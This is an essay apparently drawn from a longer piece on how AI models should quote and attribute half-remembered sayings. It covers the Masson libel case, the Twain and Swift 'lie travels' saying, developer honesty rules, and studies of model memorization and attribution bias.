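The Court rejected it, partly because writers have to alter speech at least a little, and Masson himself conceded that correcting grammar was no falsehood. A reporter working from notes reconstructs sentences, knowing that some of the words may not be the speaker's. Under such a rule, that reporter would lose legal protection even after reporting the substance correctly. Even with a tape recording, someone has to add punctuation and make rambling speech intelligible. The justices saw no workable way to distinguish tidying a quotation from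 changing it, except by asking what the words convey to a reasonable reader. Libel law also exists to compensate people for damage to their reputations, and a change that leaves the meaning alone doesn't cause any.

A deliberate alteration counts as knowing falsehood only if it produces "a material change in the meaning conveyed by the statement". Under this test, a writer can change nearly all the words without materially changing the meaning, while a small cut can change it. Malcolm quoted Masson as saying "it sounded better" when he had said he "just liked it", which is very different wording, but the Court found the difference immaterial. Her passage about the honorable thing stays close to the tape, but she cut the part about saving face and returning to the job. The cut made Masson look like a man who refused to do what was honorable, when on the tape he was also refusing a bargain.

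The Supreme Court still gave weight to quotation marks. The appeals court had protected any altered quotation that was a "rational interpretation" of what the speaker said. The Supreme Court accepted that authors need room to interpret an ambiguous source, but held that quotation marks tell readers they are not getting an interpretation. If journalists could put their own interpretations in quotation marks, readers couldn't tell them from the speaker's actual words. Quotation marks can also make a damaging statement more harmful, because people tend to believe it more readily when it comes from the person it damages. Much of Malcolm's portrait seemed to be her subject's own description of himself.

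A language model that condenses someone's opinions into one quotable sentence is producing something like a rational interpretation. The Court explained well why it is wrong to put quotation marks around such an interpretation, and its reasoning still allows an author to give the same reading in her own words.

Justice White, joined by Justice Scalia, would have been stricter. The Court had to assume that Malcolm had attributed words to Masson that she knew he hadn't said, and White thought that was knowing falsehood by any definition. Under the majority's rule, he complained, "the reporter may lie a little, but not too much." He wrote that authors who can't remember the exact words can tell the story without claiming to quote. Readers can then decide whether to trust the author. Defenders of paraphrase want almost exactly this from a model.

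Masson eventually lost. According to Germer's *Are Quotes Sacred?* (1995), a jury found two of the five remaining quotations false, but decided that Malcolm had not been reckless about one and that the other was not defamatory. The First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Masson v. New Yorker Magazine (1991)* records that this was the second of two jury trials and that the appeals court then ended the dispute.

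### A libel rule is a low bar

*Masson* settles when a public figure can win damages in an American court, but it doesn't set a standard for how people ought to quote. A model could pass its test while putting quotation marks around invented sentences, as long as they kept the speaker's meaning.

People in the news business saw the difference at the time. Alex Kozinski, the dissenting appeals judge, thought his court's standard was lower than *The New Yorker*'s. The Los Angeles Times quoted a 1984 memo in which the magazine's editor, William Shawn, wrote that "we do not create conversations." Alice Neff Lucan, a newspaper lawyer whom Germer interviewed, explained that courts don't demand the precision of a tape recorder, but she still advised reporters who wanted to interpret a remark to "take the quote marks off of it."

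The gap appeared again in 2012, when the writer Jonah Lehrer resigned from *The New Yorker* after admitting that he had fabricated quotations from Bob Dylan. One quotation joined remarks from two interviews, from 1976 and 1984. Language Log's *Jonah Lehrer, Bob Dylan, and journalistic unquotations* (2012) contrasts his fate with Malcolm's, who was still on the magazine's staff even though Liberman thought her inventions were more numerous and more consequential. It's hard to imagine Dylan winning a libel case over Lehrer's changes, but they still ended Lehrer's job at the magazine.

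Meaning is also a difficult standard to apply to paraphrase. Goodale (1991), a press lawyer, thought that "sex, women, fun" had the same gist as the taped remarks about parties and women, and that the Court should have thrown out that part of the claim. The justices weren't willing to. Denniston (1991), in *Masson Ruling Sets Up Jury As Editor*, predicted that trials would turn into contests over what the speaker had meant, with jurors doing an editor's job. These were careful readers with the transcript available, and a model judging its own paraphrase from memory has much less evidence.

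### What an attributed paraphrase has to get right

Taken together, the philosophy, the memory research and *Masson* suggest four conditions for an attributed paraphrase:

1. **The person expressed this view.** It isn't enough that the view suits them, or that they reported someone else's.
2. **The paraphrase keeps the strength and scope.** "May" does not become "will", and "some" does not become "all".
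3. **Any inference is labeled as inference.** The reader can tell where the person's view stops and the model's reading starts.
4. **There are no quotation marks.** The model adds them only to words it has checked.

The second condition is probably the easiest to break by accident. In the 1980s a *Denver Post* reporter quoted Colorado's governor, Richard Lamm, as saying, "You got a duty to die and get out of the way." *The Boston Globe* ran a cartoon of him kicking old people off a cliff. Lamm had said "We've got a duty to die", and went on to talk about machines, artificial hearts and letting the next generation build a reasonable life. Germer explains that the reporter had guessed at a word he couldn't quite hear, and that an editor had removed an ellipsis.

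The *Post* would still have been wrong without the quotation marks. "Lamm said that old people have a duty to die" contains the same mistake, because he said "we". A better paraphrase is that Lamm said people, himself included, have a duty to die and get their machines and artificial hearts out of their children's way. A faithful paraphrase has to keep the harshness of what he said.

The first and third conditions depend heavily on the verb. "Gandhi wrote in 1913 that the world would change if people changed themselves" reports a specific act, which one document can prove. "Gandhi held that people should begin by changing themselves" describes a settled opinion. One remark is weak evidence for that, since people exaggerate, joke and change their minds, and a claim about a living person's opinion can also go out of date. "Gandhi would tell this year's graduates to start with themselves" is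 a prediction by whoever writes the sentence, and should be presented as one.

John Dean could reliably have testified that Nixon was involved in the cover-up, but not that Nixon said a particular thing on a particular afternoon. A model trained on many discussions of a thinker may similarly have good grounds for writing "she holds" but poor grounds for "she said in her 1998 lecture". In that case, it should write "she holds" and leave out the lecture.

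"Would say" is especially risky for language models, which can easily produce an opinion that suits a famous name. A single edit from "she would say" to "she said" turns the sentence into a false report.

### One remark by Justin Trudeau

The Trudeau case shows how the standards differ. According to the *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit*, Trudeau said "It's a very stupid thing to do," but ChatGPT quoted him as saying "stupid trade war".

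Under the strict rule, the quotation is wrong, however close it is, because it doesn't contain Trudeau's words in his order.

Under *Masson* the answer is probably the opposite. Trudeau did call something stupid, and he was talking about the trade war. The change in wording looks much closer to "it sounded better" than to "intellectual gigolo", and it's hard to see how it could have damaged his reputation. One might still argue that "a very stupid thing to do" criticizes a decision while "stupid trade war" sneers at the whole conflict, and the toolkit does treat the change in tone as potentially misleading.

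A model following the paraphrase view would write something like "Trudeau said that the trade war was a very stupid idea." This keeps "very", which ChatGPT's version lost, without presenting the words as his exact phrase. The model still has to identify what "it" referred to in Trudeau's sentence. If he meant the American decision to impose tariffs, the paraphrase should name that decision, because "the trade war" spreads the blame to both sides. His sentence alone doesn't show which he meant, so someone would have to read what came before it.

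The example came from Radio-Canada, a French-language broadcaster, so the toolkit's English wording may be a translation. That would weaken any claim to have Trudeau's exact English words but barely affect the paraphrase.

The case also suggests a risk in paraphrasing. If Radio-Canada's evaluator was right about the likely origin of the mistake, ChatGPT turned journalists' fair summary of Trudeau's remark into a quotation from him. A chatbot's own paraphrase could also end up being repeated as a quotation, particularly if it's short and catchy and the user asked for a quotation. The model can reduce this risk by telling the user that the sentence is a summary and that the person used different words.

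### Errors without quotation marks

The main objection to this view is that a paraphrase can misstate someone's opinion without anybody noticing. The toolkit has several examples from the same 2025 evaluation of chatbots, and none of them depends on quotation marks:

- Gemini listed the Swedish broadcaster SVT among the critics who say that Viktor Orbán has undermined democratic institutions in Hungary. The opinion was not SVT's, and its evaluator called the answer "deeply troubling".
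- Copilot credited the German broadcaster ZDF with an analysis showing that climate change had raised the risk of fires around Los Angeles. The claim came from Clair Barnes, a researcher at Imperial College London.
- ChatGPT stated that Janne Toivonen, a reporter at the Finnish broadcaster Yle, had written that Orbán weakened the independence of the judiciary. Toivonen's article didn't discuss that.
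- ChatGPT cited the Belgian broadcaster RTBF for the judgment that Donald Trump used "simplistic, even flawed" methods to set tariffs. RTBF had used neither word.

All four errors are plausible. Orbán's critics say such things, and a reporter who writes that Orbán has concentrated power might well have mentioned the courts. The SVT error is perhaps the most damaging, because a public broadcaster depends on its reputation for impartiality and the answer made it a participant in the dispute. A rule about quotation marks would not have prevented any of these mistakes.

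Inaccurate paraphrases are also harder to detect than misquotations. A reader who doubts a quotation can search for the exact words, and finding nothing is a reason for suspicion. To check a paraphrase like the claim about Toivonen, someone has to read the whole article and make sure it never mentions the judiciary. Even people who took part in the original conversation may disagree about whether a report is fair. Tillinghast, in *Newspaper Errors*, notes that news sources find at least one mistake in about half the articles that cite them, usually a misquotation, an omission or distorted emphasis. When he took the complaints to the reporters, they disputed most.

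Defenders can answer part of this by pointing out that a model that applied the conditions properly would not have written any of these answers. The SVT and ZDF answers fail the first condition, because each broadcaster had carried someone else's opinion. The Toivonen answer adds a charge he never made, and the RTBF answer presents a chatbot's verdict as a broadcaster's. It would also help to say where the person expressed the view, because "Gandhi wrote in 1913" gives a reader somewhere to start looking and "Gandhi believed" does not.

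But paraphrase protects only against a poor memory for wording. A model that is wrong about who said something will usually get the paraphrase wrong too, and it can be just as confident that the first condition holds. The Delaware lawyer's corrected brief had no quotation marks around its invented holdings, and the judge still found them false.

A paraphrase would serve the speechwriter if the question were what Gandhi thought about changing the world. The model could give the 1913 idea in a sentence, under his name, and meet all four conditions. But the speechwriter asked for exact words and may well put quotation marks around the model's answer.

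## The case for quoting from memory and stating the doubt

On this view, a model without a source should give the speechwriter Gandhi's line as it remembers it and say exactly which part it is unsure of. Declining to give exact words, or summarizing what Gandhi thought, doesn't help much with a speech.

A good reference librarian, asked for the Gandhi line about change, might say that she knows the slogan but doubts it's Gandhi's, and that she vaguely remembers a connection to a schoolteacher in the 1970s. She hasn't checked anything yet, but her visitor now has a reason to doubt the attribution and something to look up. She would be less useful if she said nothing until she had found the book.

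Unlike a paraphrase, remembered words also give the user something to paste into a search engine, and even slightly wrong wording will often lead to the right page.

### Where the traveling lie came from

Suppose a user asks, "Which book has Mark Twain's line, 'A lie can travel halfway around the world while the truth puts on its shoes'?" The user is sure Twain said it and wants only the source.

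There is probably no such book. The saying seems to descend from Jonathan Swift, who wrote in 1710, "Falsehood flies, and the truth comes limping after it." In a mailing list post, *variation on a theme*, O'Toole (2023) credits Bonnie Taylor-Blake with finding the phrase in Swift's essay in 2005. *The Art of Political Lying* (2017), a post on Thinkwolf's personal blog, identifies the essay as *The Examiner* No. XIV, dated November 9, and adds that Ovid wrote about rumor some 1,700 years earlier.

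Swift's sentence doesn't mention the world or footwear. Later versions added them in stages. O'Toole's website Quote Investigator traced those stages, and Rocky Flats Facts' *Lie Travels Around the Globe* summarizes them. PolitiFact supplies the entries for 1855 and 1919.

| Year | How the saying ran |
|---|---|
| 1710 | Swift has falsehood flying and truth limping after it |
| 1787 | Falsehood reaches "every corner of the earth" |
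| 1820 | Lies fly from "Maine to Georgia" while truth is "pulling her boots on" |
| 1834 | Error runs "half over the world" while truth is "putting on his boots" |
| 1855 | The Baptist preacher Charles Haddon Spurgeon reportedly uses a version with boots |
| 1919 | A version with boots appears under Mark Twain's name |
| 1924 | A lie circles the globe while truth is "lacing its shoes on" |

Twain died in 1910, and Quote Investigator's entry, as reproduced by Zeus News, describes the 1919 attribution as too weak to link him to the saying. Qatar Tribune's *That Wasn't Twain*, a syndicated *New York Times* article, reports that a Victorian preacher made the modern version popular. The preacher is presumably Spurgeon, but he didn't invent the image of the boots, which was in circulation by 1820.

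People also credit the saying to Churchill. PolitiFact looked into it after the quarterback Colin Kaepernick did so. The Churchill historian Richard Langworth traced that version to Cordell Hull, Franklin Roosevelt's secretary of state, who had truth pulling on its "breeches". Langworth also remarked that Churchill would have said "trousers", but that is weak evidence against the attribution.

Swift therefore deserves credit only for his own sentence. A model that replaced Twain's name with Swift's but kept the user's wording about shoes would be making a new misattribution.

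### What evidence each label needs

People who trace quotations need words for different degrees of doubt. Wikiquote, the free collection of quotations run alongside Wikipedia, puts disputed and misattributed lines under separate headings on many of its pages about famous people. Roughly, the usual labels call for the following evidence:

- *Sourced*: a document or recording in which the person uses the words, like Swift's essay.
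- *Attributed*: someone who credits the person with the words. How much this is worth depends on who they were and when they wrote, and an unexplained credit nine years after the speaker's death is worth little.
- *Disputed*: real evidence on both sides, such as a witness who heard the remark and a good reason to doubt the witness.
- *Misattributed*: evidence that the credit is wrong.

Misattribution is the hardest to establish because it involves proving a negative. On its page *Misattributed*, the fact-checking site Snopes says it applies the rating when a person didn't speak or write the words credited to them. But nobody can search everything Twain said in conversation, so checkers look for earlier uses by other people, search the person's known works, and try to find out when the credit first appeared.

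Damron and O'Toole also differ in how firmly they report the result. In *Did Winston Churchill Author This Quote About How Fast Lies Travel?*, Damron (2019) did not find the saying in any of Churchill's speeches or books and gave the verdict "False", but wrote in the explanation only that there is "no evidence" the line is his. O'Toole is more careful throughout. He concludes that he knows of "no substantive support" so far for crediting either Twain or Churchill, which Alt News quoted after an Indian television anchor credited the line to Twain. A model would do well to copy O'Toole's wording, because it allows for evidence that may still be found.

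A person can also repeat a line without having coined it. Snopes notes that George Washington at least knew the saying that it is better to be alone than in bad company, though people wrongly credit him with coining it. Twain may well have repeated the joke about the shoes. A careful answer to "Did Twain say this?" is that no good evidence links him to it and that others used it earlier.

Another quotation tracer, Popik, reports in two sentences what he knows and doesn't know about a line's origin. "A lie has speed, but truth has endurance" appears on many posters under the name Edgar J. Mohn. In *A lie has speed, but truth has endurance*, Popik writes that it is not known who Mohn is or when he said this, and that the line has been in print since at least 1993.

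A quotation's popularity doesn't count as evidence for any of the labels. According to OUPblog, Oxford University Press's blog, many people take it as proof of a line's origin that the line is "widely quoted" and sounds about right. The blog also lists Abraham Lincoln, Maya Angelou, Oscar Wilde and Groucho Marx among the people who tend to get credit for other people's lines. A model should probably be more suspicious of a good line when it is attributed to one of them.

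### Saying which part is in doubt

A model can be sure of the words and wrong about the speaker, as with the Gandhi slogan, or sure of the speaker and vague about the words. "I think" in front of the whole sentence doesn't tell the user which. These are possible wordings for Mayor Brandt's remark about the bridge, from firm to weak:

| Strength | Wording | Speaker | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm | "Those are her words." | "That was Mayor Brandt." | "She said it at the March council meeting." |
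| Fairly sure | "I may have a word or two wrong." | "I'm fairly sure it was Mayor Brandt." | "I think it was at a council meeting." |
| Unsure | "It went something like this." | "It was Brandt or her deputy." | "It may have been a meeting or an interview." |
| Weak | "I remember the point but not the words." | "People credit Brandt, but I know of no record of it." | "I don't know where it comes from." |

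The model can tell the user how confident it is about the speaker, the wording and the source separately. It can do this in one sentence, such as "I'm fairly sure it was Mayor Brandt, and I may have a word or two wrong, but I don't know where she said it." When the model can't recall any of the exact words, it should drop the quotation marks. This view then recommends the same thing as the paraphrase view.

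Many chatbots instead show one general notice, such as "AI can make mistakes, so check important information." The notice is true, but it helps readers much less than stating doubt about a particular quotation. Suppose a chatbot gets 70 of every 100 remembered quotations right. If all 100 carry the same notice, the chance that a reader is looking at a correct one is 70% with or without it.

Now suppose the chatbot states a doubt only when it seems unsure, and in doing so flags 24 of the 30 wrong quotations and 14 of the 70 right ones. (The numbers are invented.) The reader's position changes a lot:

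- Of the 38 quotations with a stated doubt, 14 are right, or about 37%.
- Of the 62 without one, 56 are right, or about 90%.

Stating doubt helps only if models do it in the right places, so the benefit depends on whether they can detect their own uncertainty. People presumably stop reading a notice that appears under every answer. A specific doubt also makes a quotation easier to check, because users can open the text if the wording is uncertain or look for earlier uses of the line if the speaker is.

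### Answering the person who credits Twain

The worst reply to the user who wants Twain's book is to supply one:

> It comes from a lecture Twain gave in the 1880s.

The lecture is invented, and the user now has a false source to go with the false name. A vaguer reply is safer but not much more useful:

> This quote is commonly attributed to Mark Twain, though online attributions can be unreliable. Please verify it before use.

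Nothing in it is false, but it would fit thousands of other quotations just as well, and the user could easily read it as a qualified yes.

A model that has heard of the Swift connection can also overcorrect:

> Twain never said that. Jonathan Swift did, in 1710.

The first sentence claims more than anyone can know, and the second gives Swift words he didn't write. A better answer keeps the doubts apart:

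> That line probably isn't Twain's, so I can't point you to a book. A version appeared under his name in 1919, nine years after his death, and I don't know of anything like it in his own writing. The idea goes back at least to Jonathan Swift, who wrote in 1710, "Falsehood flies, and the truth comes limping after it." I'm sure about Swift and the year, and fairly sure of the wording. The version with the shoes came later and has no clear author, so I'd call it an old saying.

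The correction comes first because the user's question is based on a mistake. The answer also gives the user two honest options: quote Swift's line and credit him, or use the familiar line without attribution. If the model has web search, it should check the quotation before answering, and it can then drop most of the hedging.

If a user asks whether Swift wrote that falsehood flies and the truth comes limping after it, the model should say yes and name the essay, because a warning would make a genuine quotation look doubtful.

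If someone remembers Swift's line as "Lies fly and truth limps behind", they have attributed it correctly and only the wording needs correcting. The model can give the wording it remembers and say how sure it is.

For the Mohn line, a model could say that *Reader's Digest* printed it under Mohn's name in 1993 and that it doesn't know who Mohn was. It shouldn't attribute the line to somebody more famous. Popik also found a newspaper verse from 1964 that begins "A lie has speed on any track", so part of the wording may predate the attribution to Mohn.

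A line for a speech is different because the audience will never see the model's explanation. The model has to put the uncertainty into the line itself or remove it. "There's an old saying that a lie can travel halfway around the world" works well because it avoids a wrong attribution by naming nobody. For the graduation speech, the model could offer "In the early 1970s a Brooklyn teacher named Arleen Lorrance wrote, 'Be the change you want to see happen.'" Some speakers will still prefer to name Gandhi, but they'll know about Lorrance when they choose.

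### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

Both companies publish rules that fit this view fairly well, although neither wrote them with half-remembered quotations in mind.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) describes how the company wants its models to behave. Its October 2025 sections on honesty and uncertainty contain no rule about quotations, but their rule of thumb is that a model should express uncertainty whenever doing so would, or should, affect what the user does. The model should normally use everyday phrases such as "I think" instead of percentages, and it can put a qualifier next to the doubtful part of an answer or at the end.

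The closest thing to a quotation among OpenAI's examples is an MD5 hash, a 32-character code that a program computes from a piece of text. One wrong character makes it useless. The hash of "hello" appears in many online programming tutorials, so OpenAI wants the model to give it from memory and considers adding "If I remember correctly" a minor fault. For the hash of "gremlin", which the model has no reason to have memorized, the model should say it isn't sure and recommend a tool. By the same reasoning, a model could quote Austen's opening sentence without hedging and decline to guess at a line from an obscure interview.

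The comparison fails for the Gandhi slogan because no automatic check exposes a wrong attribution. A programmer who copies a wrong hash will find out when the check fails, so wrong hashes shouldn't last long in tutorials.

OpenAI also tells models not to change a factual answer to agree with the user, which bears on the Twain question. In August 2026, OpenAI updated the Spec to clarify how models should handle false or unsupported premises (*Model Release Notes*, 2026).

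Anthropic's standard is more general. The honesty section of *Claude's Constitution* (2026) doesn't mention quotations either, but it asks that Anthropic's model, Claude, be calibrated, so that it "avoids conveying beliefs with more or less confidence than it actually has". This rules out both the invented lecture and needless hedging about Austen. Claude should also never create a false impression through misleading implication, as quotation marks around a guess arguably do. Anthropic also counts deliberately vague answers as a breach of honesty when they are given to avoid controversy or placate someone.

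Anthropic is more specific in its system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation. In the November 2026 instructions in *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026), Anthropic tells Claude to say when it isn't certain that something it recalls is true, and to suggest turning on web search. Anthropic also tells Claude to keep caveats brief, which favors stating one precise doubt over writing a paragraph of warnings.

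Under the same prompt, Claude "avoids persuasive content that attributes fictional quotes to real public figures" and avoids creative writing about real, named public figures. Honesty alone wouldn't require this, because Anthropic's constitution doesn't treat a false statement as a lie when both sides know it isn't a sincere claim. OpenAI similarly lets a model make up government statistics for a satirical article. But an invented quotation can mislead people outside the conversation who don't know it was invented. The rule covers deliberate invention, and the published prompt gives no instruction for a real quotation that Claude only half remembers.

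A copyright rule can prevent a model from quoting even when it remembers the words perfectly. Under the September 2026 instructions in Anthropic's *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), Claude does not reproduce song lyrics, poems, or passages from books and articles, even in part, except for lyrics and poems first published before 1929. Read literally, the exception doesn't cover novels, so Claude might not be allowed to quote Austen's opening sentence, even though it is out of copyright. Claude would have to describe a passage from a recent memoir rather than quote it, however well it remembered the words.

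The lack of a quotation rule in the published prompts isn't conclusive. In *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*, Willison (2026) describes asking Fable 5.1 about a rule missing from its published prompt. According to its reply, the model's full instructions also include unpublished blocks, among them guidelines for web search and citation. Those blocks could easily contain a rule about quotations.

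Published rules also don't guarantee behavior. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says the Spec is a target that current models don't fully meet. *SpecEval* (2025) tested 16 models from six developers against more than 100 published statements about how models should behave, and found compliance gaps of up to 20%. Those models are old, and the figure covers all kinds of behavior, so it is weak evidence of how often today's chatbots hedge a quotation properly.

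### A doubtful quotation is still a quotation

People who hold the strict view will object that quotation marks mean these are the person's exact words. Adding "but I may have the wording wrong" partly retracts that claim, so they think a model shouldn't use quotation marks when the wording is uncertain.

Readers accept quotation marks around conversations that an author admits to recreating, as the Supreme Court noted in *Masson*. If a model clearly states its doubt right beside the line, the user can likewise understand that the marks enclose its best recollection. The marks also show where the remembered words begin and end, which the user needs to know to search for them. If the marks still seem risky, the model can leave them off and write "it goes something like" instead.

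How well quoting from memory and stating the doubt works depends on how much the stated doubt reduces the harm from a wrong quotation. OpenAI's Model Spec ranks outcomes from best to worst as a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. Because no answer ranks above a hedged wrong one, the ranking doesn't automatically favor quoting from memory.

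OpenAI gives no scores, but some invented ones make the tradeoff clearer. Score the five outcomes 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0, and let *p* be the chance that the remembered line is right. The expected scores are:

- confident answer: 4*p*
- hedged answer: 3*p* + (1 − *p*) = 1 + 2*p*
- no answer: 2

With evenly spaced scores, there is no value of *p* at which the model does best by stating its doubt. Hedging scores higher than silence only when *p* is above one half, and in that range confidence scores higher than hedging.

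If a confident mistake is instead much worse, at −6, the confident answer is worth 4*p* − 6(1 − *p*) = 10*p* − 6, which beats hedging only when *p* is above 7/8. Between one half and 7/8, the model should quote and state its doubt. The third view depends on this range, which exists because a hedged mistake does far less harm than a confident one.

If the user deletes the hedge and pastes the line into a speech, a hedged mistake does as much harm as a confident one, so both score −6. Hedging is then worth 9*p* − 6, which is less than the confident answer unless *p* is zero, so no value of *p* makes hedging the best choice. Silence is then best for a line that is only fairly likely to be right. The disagreement with the strict view therefore depends largely on whether people pass on the doubt with the quotation.

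Quoting from memory and stating the doubt suits a conversation, where the user reads the doubt and can ask about it. But when a model drafts a news article or a legal brief in the user's name, its doubts may never reach the final reader, so it should leave the quotation out or mark the gap for the user to fill. It should be just as strict about damaging remarks attributed to living people. "I'm not certain of the wording, but I think Mayor Brandt called the voters idiots" would hurt her about as much without the opening caveat.

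## What models remember of wording and speaker

Quoting from memory makes sense only if a model usually remembers the wording and speaker correctly, or can tell when it hasn't. Recalling the wording and identifying the speaker are different problems. Large models can recite some widely copied passages word for word. For less famous lines, they name the wrong person more often than the right one, and they decline to answer far less often than they should.

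### Testing memory for wording

Researchers usually test verbatim memory by giving a model the opening of a passage from its training data and checking whether it continues with the original words. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) used 50 tokens as the opening and the next 50, roughly 40 English words, as the target.

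A model picks its tokens partly at random, so it may complete a passage correctly on one try and not on the next. The researchers therefore calculated the probability of an exact continuation, *p*, by multiplying the probabilities the model gave each of the 50 correct tokens.

If the model gives each correct token a 90% chance, the probability *p* that it gets all 50 right is only about 0.5%, because 0.9⁵⁰ is about 0.005. The researchers counted a passage as memorized when *p* was at least 0.1%, which requires about 87% per token.

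Given the opening of a quotation from *The Great Gatsby*, a version of Meta's Llama 1 with 30 billion parameters had about a 35% chance of producing the rest word for word. That requires a probability of roughly 98% per token, which can't be due to luck. When the researchers tested Llama 3.1 on a 2025 novel it could not have seen, no passage reached a probability of one in a quadrillion, apart from the copyright notice and some popular quotations.

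Models memorize some books far more completely than others. Llama 3.1 70B could recite about 0.6% of the passages picked at random from a collection of nearly 200,000 books. It had memorized nearly all of *1984* and the first Harry Potter novel, but less than 0.4% of Richard Kadrey's *Sandman Slim*. A model's average recall across books is therefore a poor guide to whether it can quote a particular line accurately.

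A model can also learn a famous quotation without training on the book it appears in. Microsoft's Phi 4 did not train on whole copyrighted books, and Cooper and colleagues found that it could recite almost nothing from Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power*. The exceptions were four short passages where Coates quotes famous words, including verses from the King James Bible and part of Barack Obama's 2004 convention speech. Phi 4 presumably learned them from the many other pages that repeat them. This is encouraging for anyone who wants a chatbot to quote well-known lines from memory.

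But the test is much easier than the speechwriter's request. Someone with a half-remembered quotation supplies a topic, a name and perhaps a few wrong words rather than 50 exact tokens. Longer openings brought out passages that shorter ones didn't, so a vague question presumably brings out fewer. The models in the test also only continued text, whereas developers train chatbots further to hold a conversation. The results are therefore strong evidence of what a model has stored, but weaker evidence of what it will say when asked.

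### Copies and retellings

Repetition seems to matter most in determining which passages a model memorizes, but outsiders can rarely prove it because they don't know how often a line appeared in a commercial model's training data. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) trained their own models so that they could control this. They removed documents that matched their test passages from a large collection of English web text, then inserted each passage 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times. The models had 1 billion or 8 billion parameters and were trained on 100 billion or 500 billion tokens.

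Some test items were pairs of sentences that say the same thing in different words, such as two versions of a news headline. The researchers inserted one sentence from each pair into the training data and later checked which one the model assigned a higher probability. The models began to favor the inserted version after as few as four copies, so even a little exposure leaves a trace of the exact wording.

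But favoring the right wording is much easier than producing it. After seeing a Wikipedia passage four times in 100 billion tokens, the larger model assigned the words a measurably higher probability but was no better at continuing the passage word for word. It only began to improve at that with 16 copies. Kuhbandner's readers were in a similar position, since they had verbatim memories they didn't notice.

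Four copies isn't a general threshold. The same number of copies left a weaker memory when the training text was five times larger, while larger models needed fewer copies. When a small model was trained on the passages only in the first quarter of its training, it had forgotten them by the end. Commercial models have many more parameters, which should lower the number of copies needed, but they also train on far more text, which should raise it, so nobody can infer a number for ChatGPT from these results.

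A book's popularity alone did little to help models remember its passages. Wei and colleagues inserted passages from popular and little-read books equally often, expecting models to remember the popular ones better because other web pages discuss those books. The small models showed no noticeable difference and the larger ones only a slight one. A model seems to need copies of a famous speech's exact words, not just discussion of the speech, to remember its text.

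Discussion teaches something else. The researchers also inserted biographies of invented people, as identical copies in some models and in many different wordings in others. They then tested whether the models could recover a detail such as a birthplace:

- With the rest of the biography as context, the larger model that had seen identical copies could pick the right detail every time. Its counterpart that had seen paraphrases managed 89%.
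- With only the person's name, the model that had seen paraphrases did better, at least for the biographies it had met most often.

A question like "What did Mayor Brandt say about the bridge?" is closer to the second test. If findings about invented birthplaces carry over to real opinions, a model trained on many retellings of someone's view may learn the view well without learning any fixed wording for it, as defenders of paraphrase suspect.

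### Thirty riddles

Newer chatbots still differ a lot in how exactly they recite. In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) gave nine models the first 40% of each of 30 riddles and told them to continue word for word. They counted a completion as near-verbatim if it scored at least 0.8 out of 1 on ROUGE-L, a measure based on the longest series of words that two texts share in the same order. An exact match needed every word right, ignoring capitals and punctuation.

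| Model | Near-verbatim | Exact |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 43% | 23% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43% | 13% |
| GPT-5.4 | 30% | 10% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10% | 0% |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 3% | 3% |

The gap between the columns matters for quotation. Claude Opus 4.6 completed 13 riddles near-verbatim but only 7 exactly. If it had put quotation marks around the other six, it would have altered the quotations in ways most readers would not notice. Qwen3.5 closely paraphrased many riddles but reproduced only one, so it would have done well under a rule that called for paraphrase but badly under any rule that let it quote from memory.

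Whether a model could complete a riddle depended as much on the riddle as on the model. All nine models could complete the echo riddle that begins "I speak without a mouth", which is all over the internet, but there were others that no model could complete. Testing with riddles may slightly understate how well the models remember wording, because many riddles have no official text and a model could accurately recite a different version.

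### Naming the speaker

Reciting a quotation perfectly doesn't identify its speaker. In *Attribution Bias in Large Language Models*, Berman, Chang and colleagues (2026) tested how well models attribute quotations, using a collection they assembled called AttriBench. The main set has 7,964 quotations of 5 to 30 words from 2,968 people. It contains equal numbers of quotations from white men, white women, Black men and Black women, and the researchers matched the groups for fame using the number of Google results for each name. A second set of 7,656 quotations compares white, Black, Asian and Latino authors.

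Each of 11 models received the quotations with two prompts. The direct prompt asked for the author. The indirect prompt asked for a brief summary of the context in which the line was written and didn't mention the author.

The best models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, answered the direct prompt correctly for only about 25% to 27% of the main set and scored slightly lower on the second set. At least six of the 11 models scored below 10%. The indirect prompt produced fewer correct names. GPT-5.1 fell from 26.7% to 13.0%, and Kimi K2.5 fell from 22.5% to 16.4%.

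Most of the failures were wrong names. Asked directly, GPT-5.1 gave no name for about 13% of the main set and the wrong name for roughly 60%, so when it did name someone, it was right about 31% of the time. Under the invented scores in the case for quoting from memory, giving a doubtful answer is better than declining only if the answer is more likely to be right than wrong, so GPT-5.1 should have declined far more often.

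These figures probably understate how accurate models are on the lines people usually ask about. Accuracy rose steadily with the author's fame, and the typical name in AttriBench, with about 100,000 Google results, is far less famous than Gandhi. The quotations also came without context, and many short remarks could be by almost anyone. A user who half remembers a line has usually come across it somewhere, which suggests it's better known than most of these.

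The labels also deserve some suspicion, because the quotations come from a scraped corpus, which can easily pick up misattributions. A hand check of 200 quotations found two wrong labels, too few to explain why the best models missed nearly three quarters of the authors. The researchers also discarded any quotation that the corpus listed under more than one name. That made the labels more reliable, but it must have removed many of the disputed sayings that people most need help with.

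The researchers also tested the models without web search, and they turned off step-by-step reasoning in every model that had it except one, which ran at its lowest reasoning setting. More reasoning might lead a model to reject the first name it generates. Developers have also released stronger models since. AttriBench therefore measures quick answers from memory by slightly older models, and today's best chatbots very likely do better, though not necessarily well.

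### Whose names go missing

The models were better at recognizing white men than equally famous people from other groups. GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were about 10 percentage points more accurate for white men than for any other group in the main set, and the models did worst with Black women. In the second set, nine of the 11 models named white authors correctly at least twice as often as Latino or Asian authors.

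With the indirect prompt, models often summarized the context of a quotation without naming anyone, and they left out some groups more than others. The table shows how often four of the models named no author.

| Model | White men | White women | Black men | Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 25.8% | 36.0% | 35.5% | 40.3% |
| GPT-5.1 | 47.1% | 60.3% | 59.8% | 63.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 54.4% | 65.6% | 67.3% | 68.9% |
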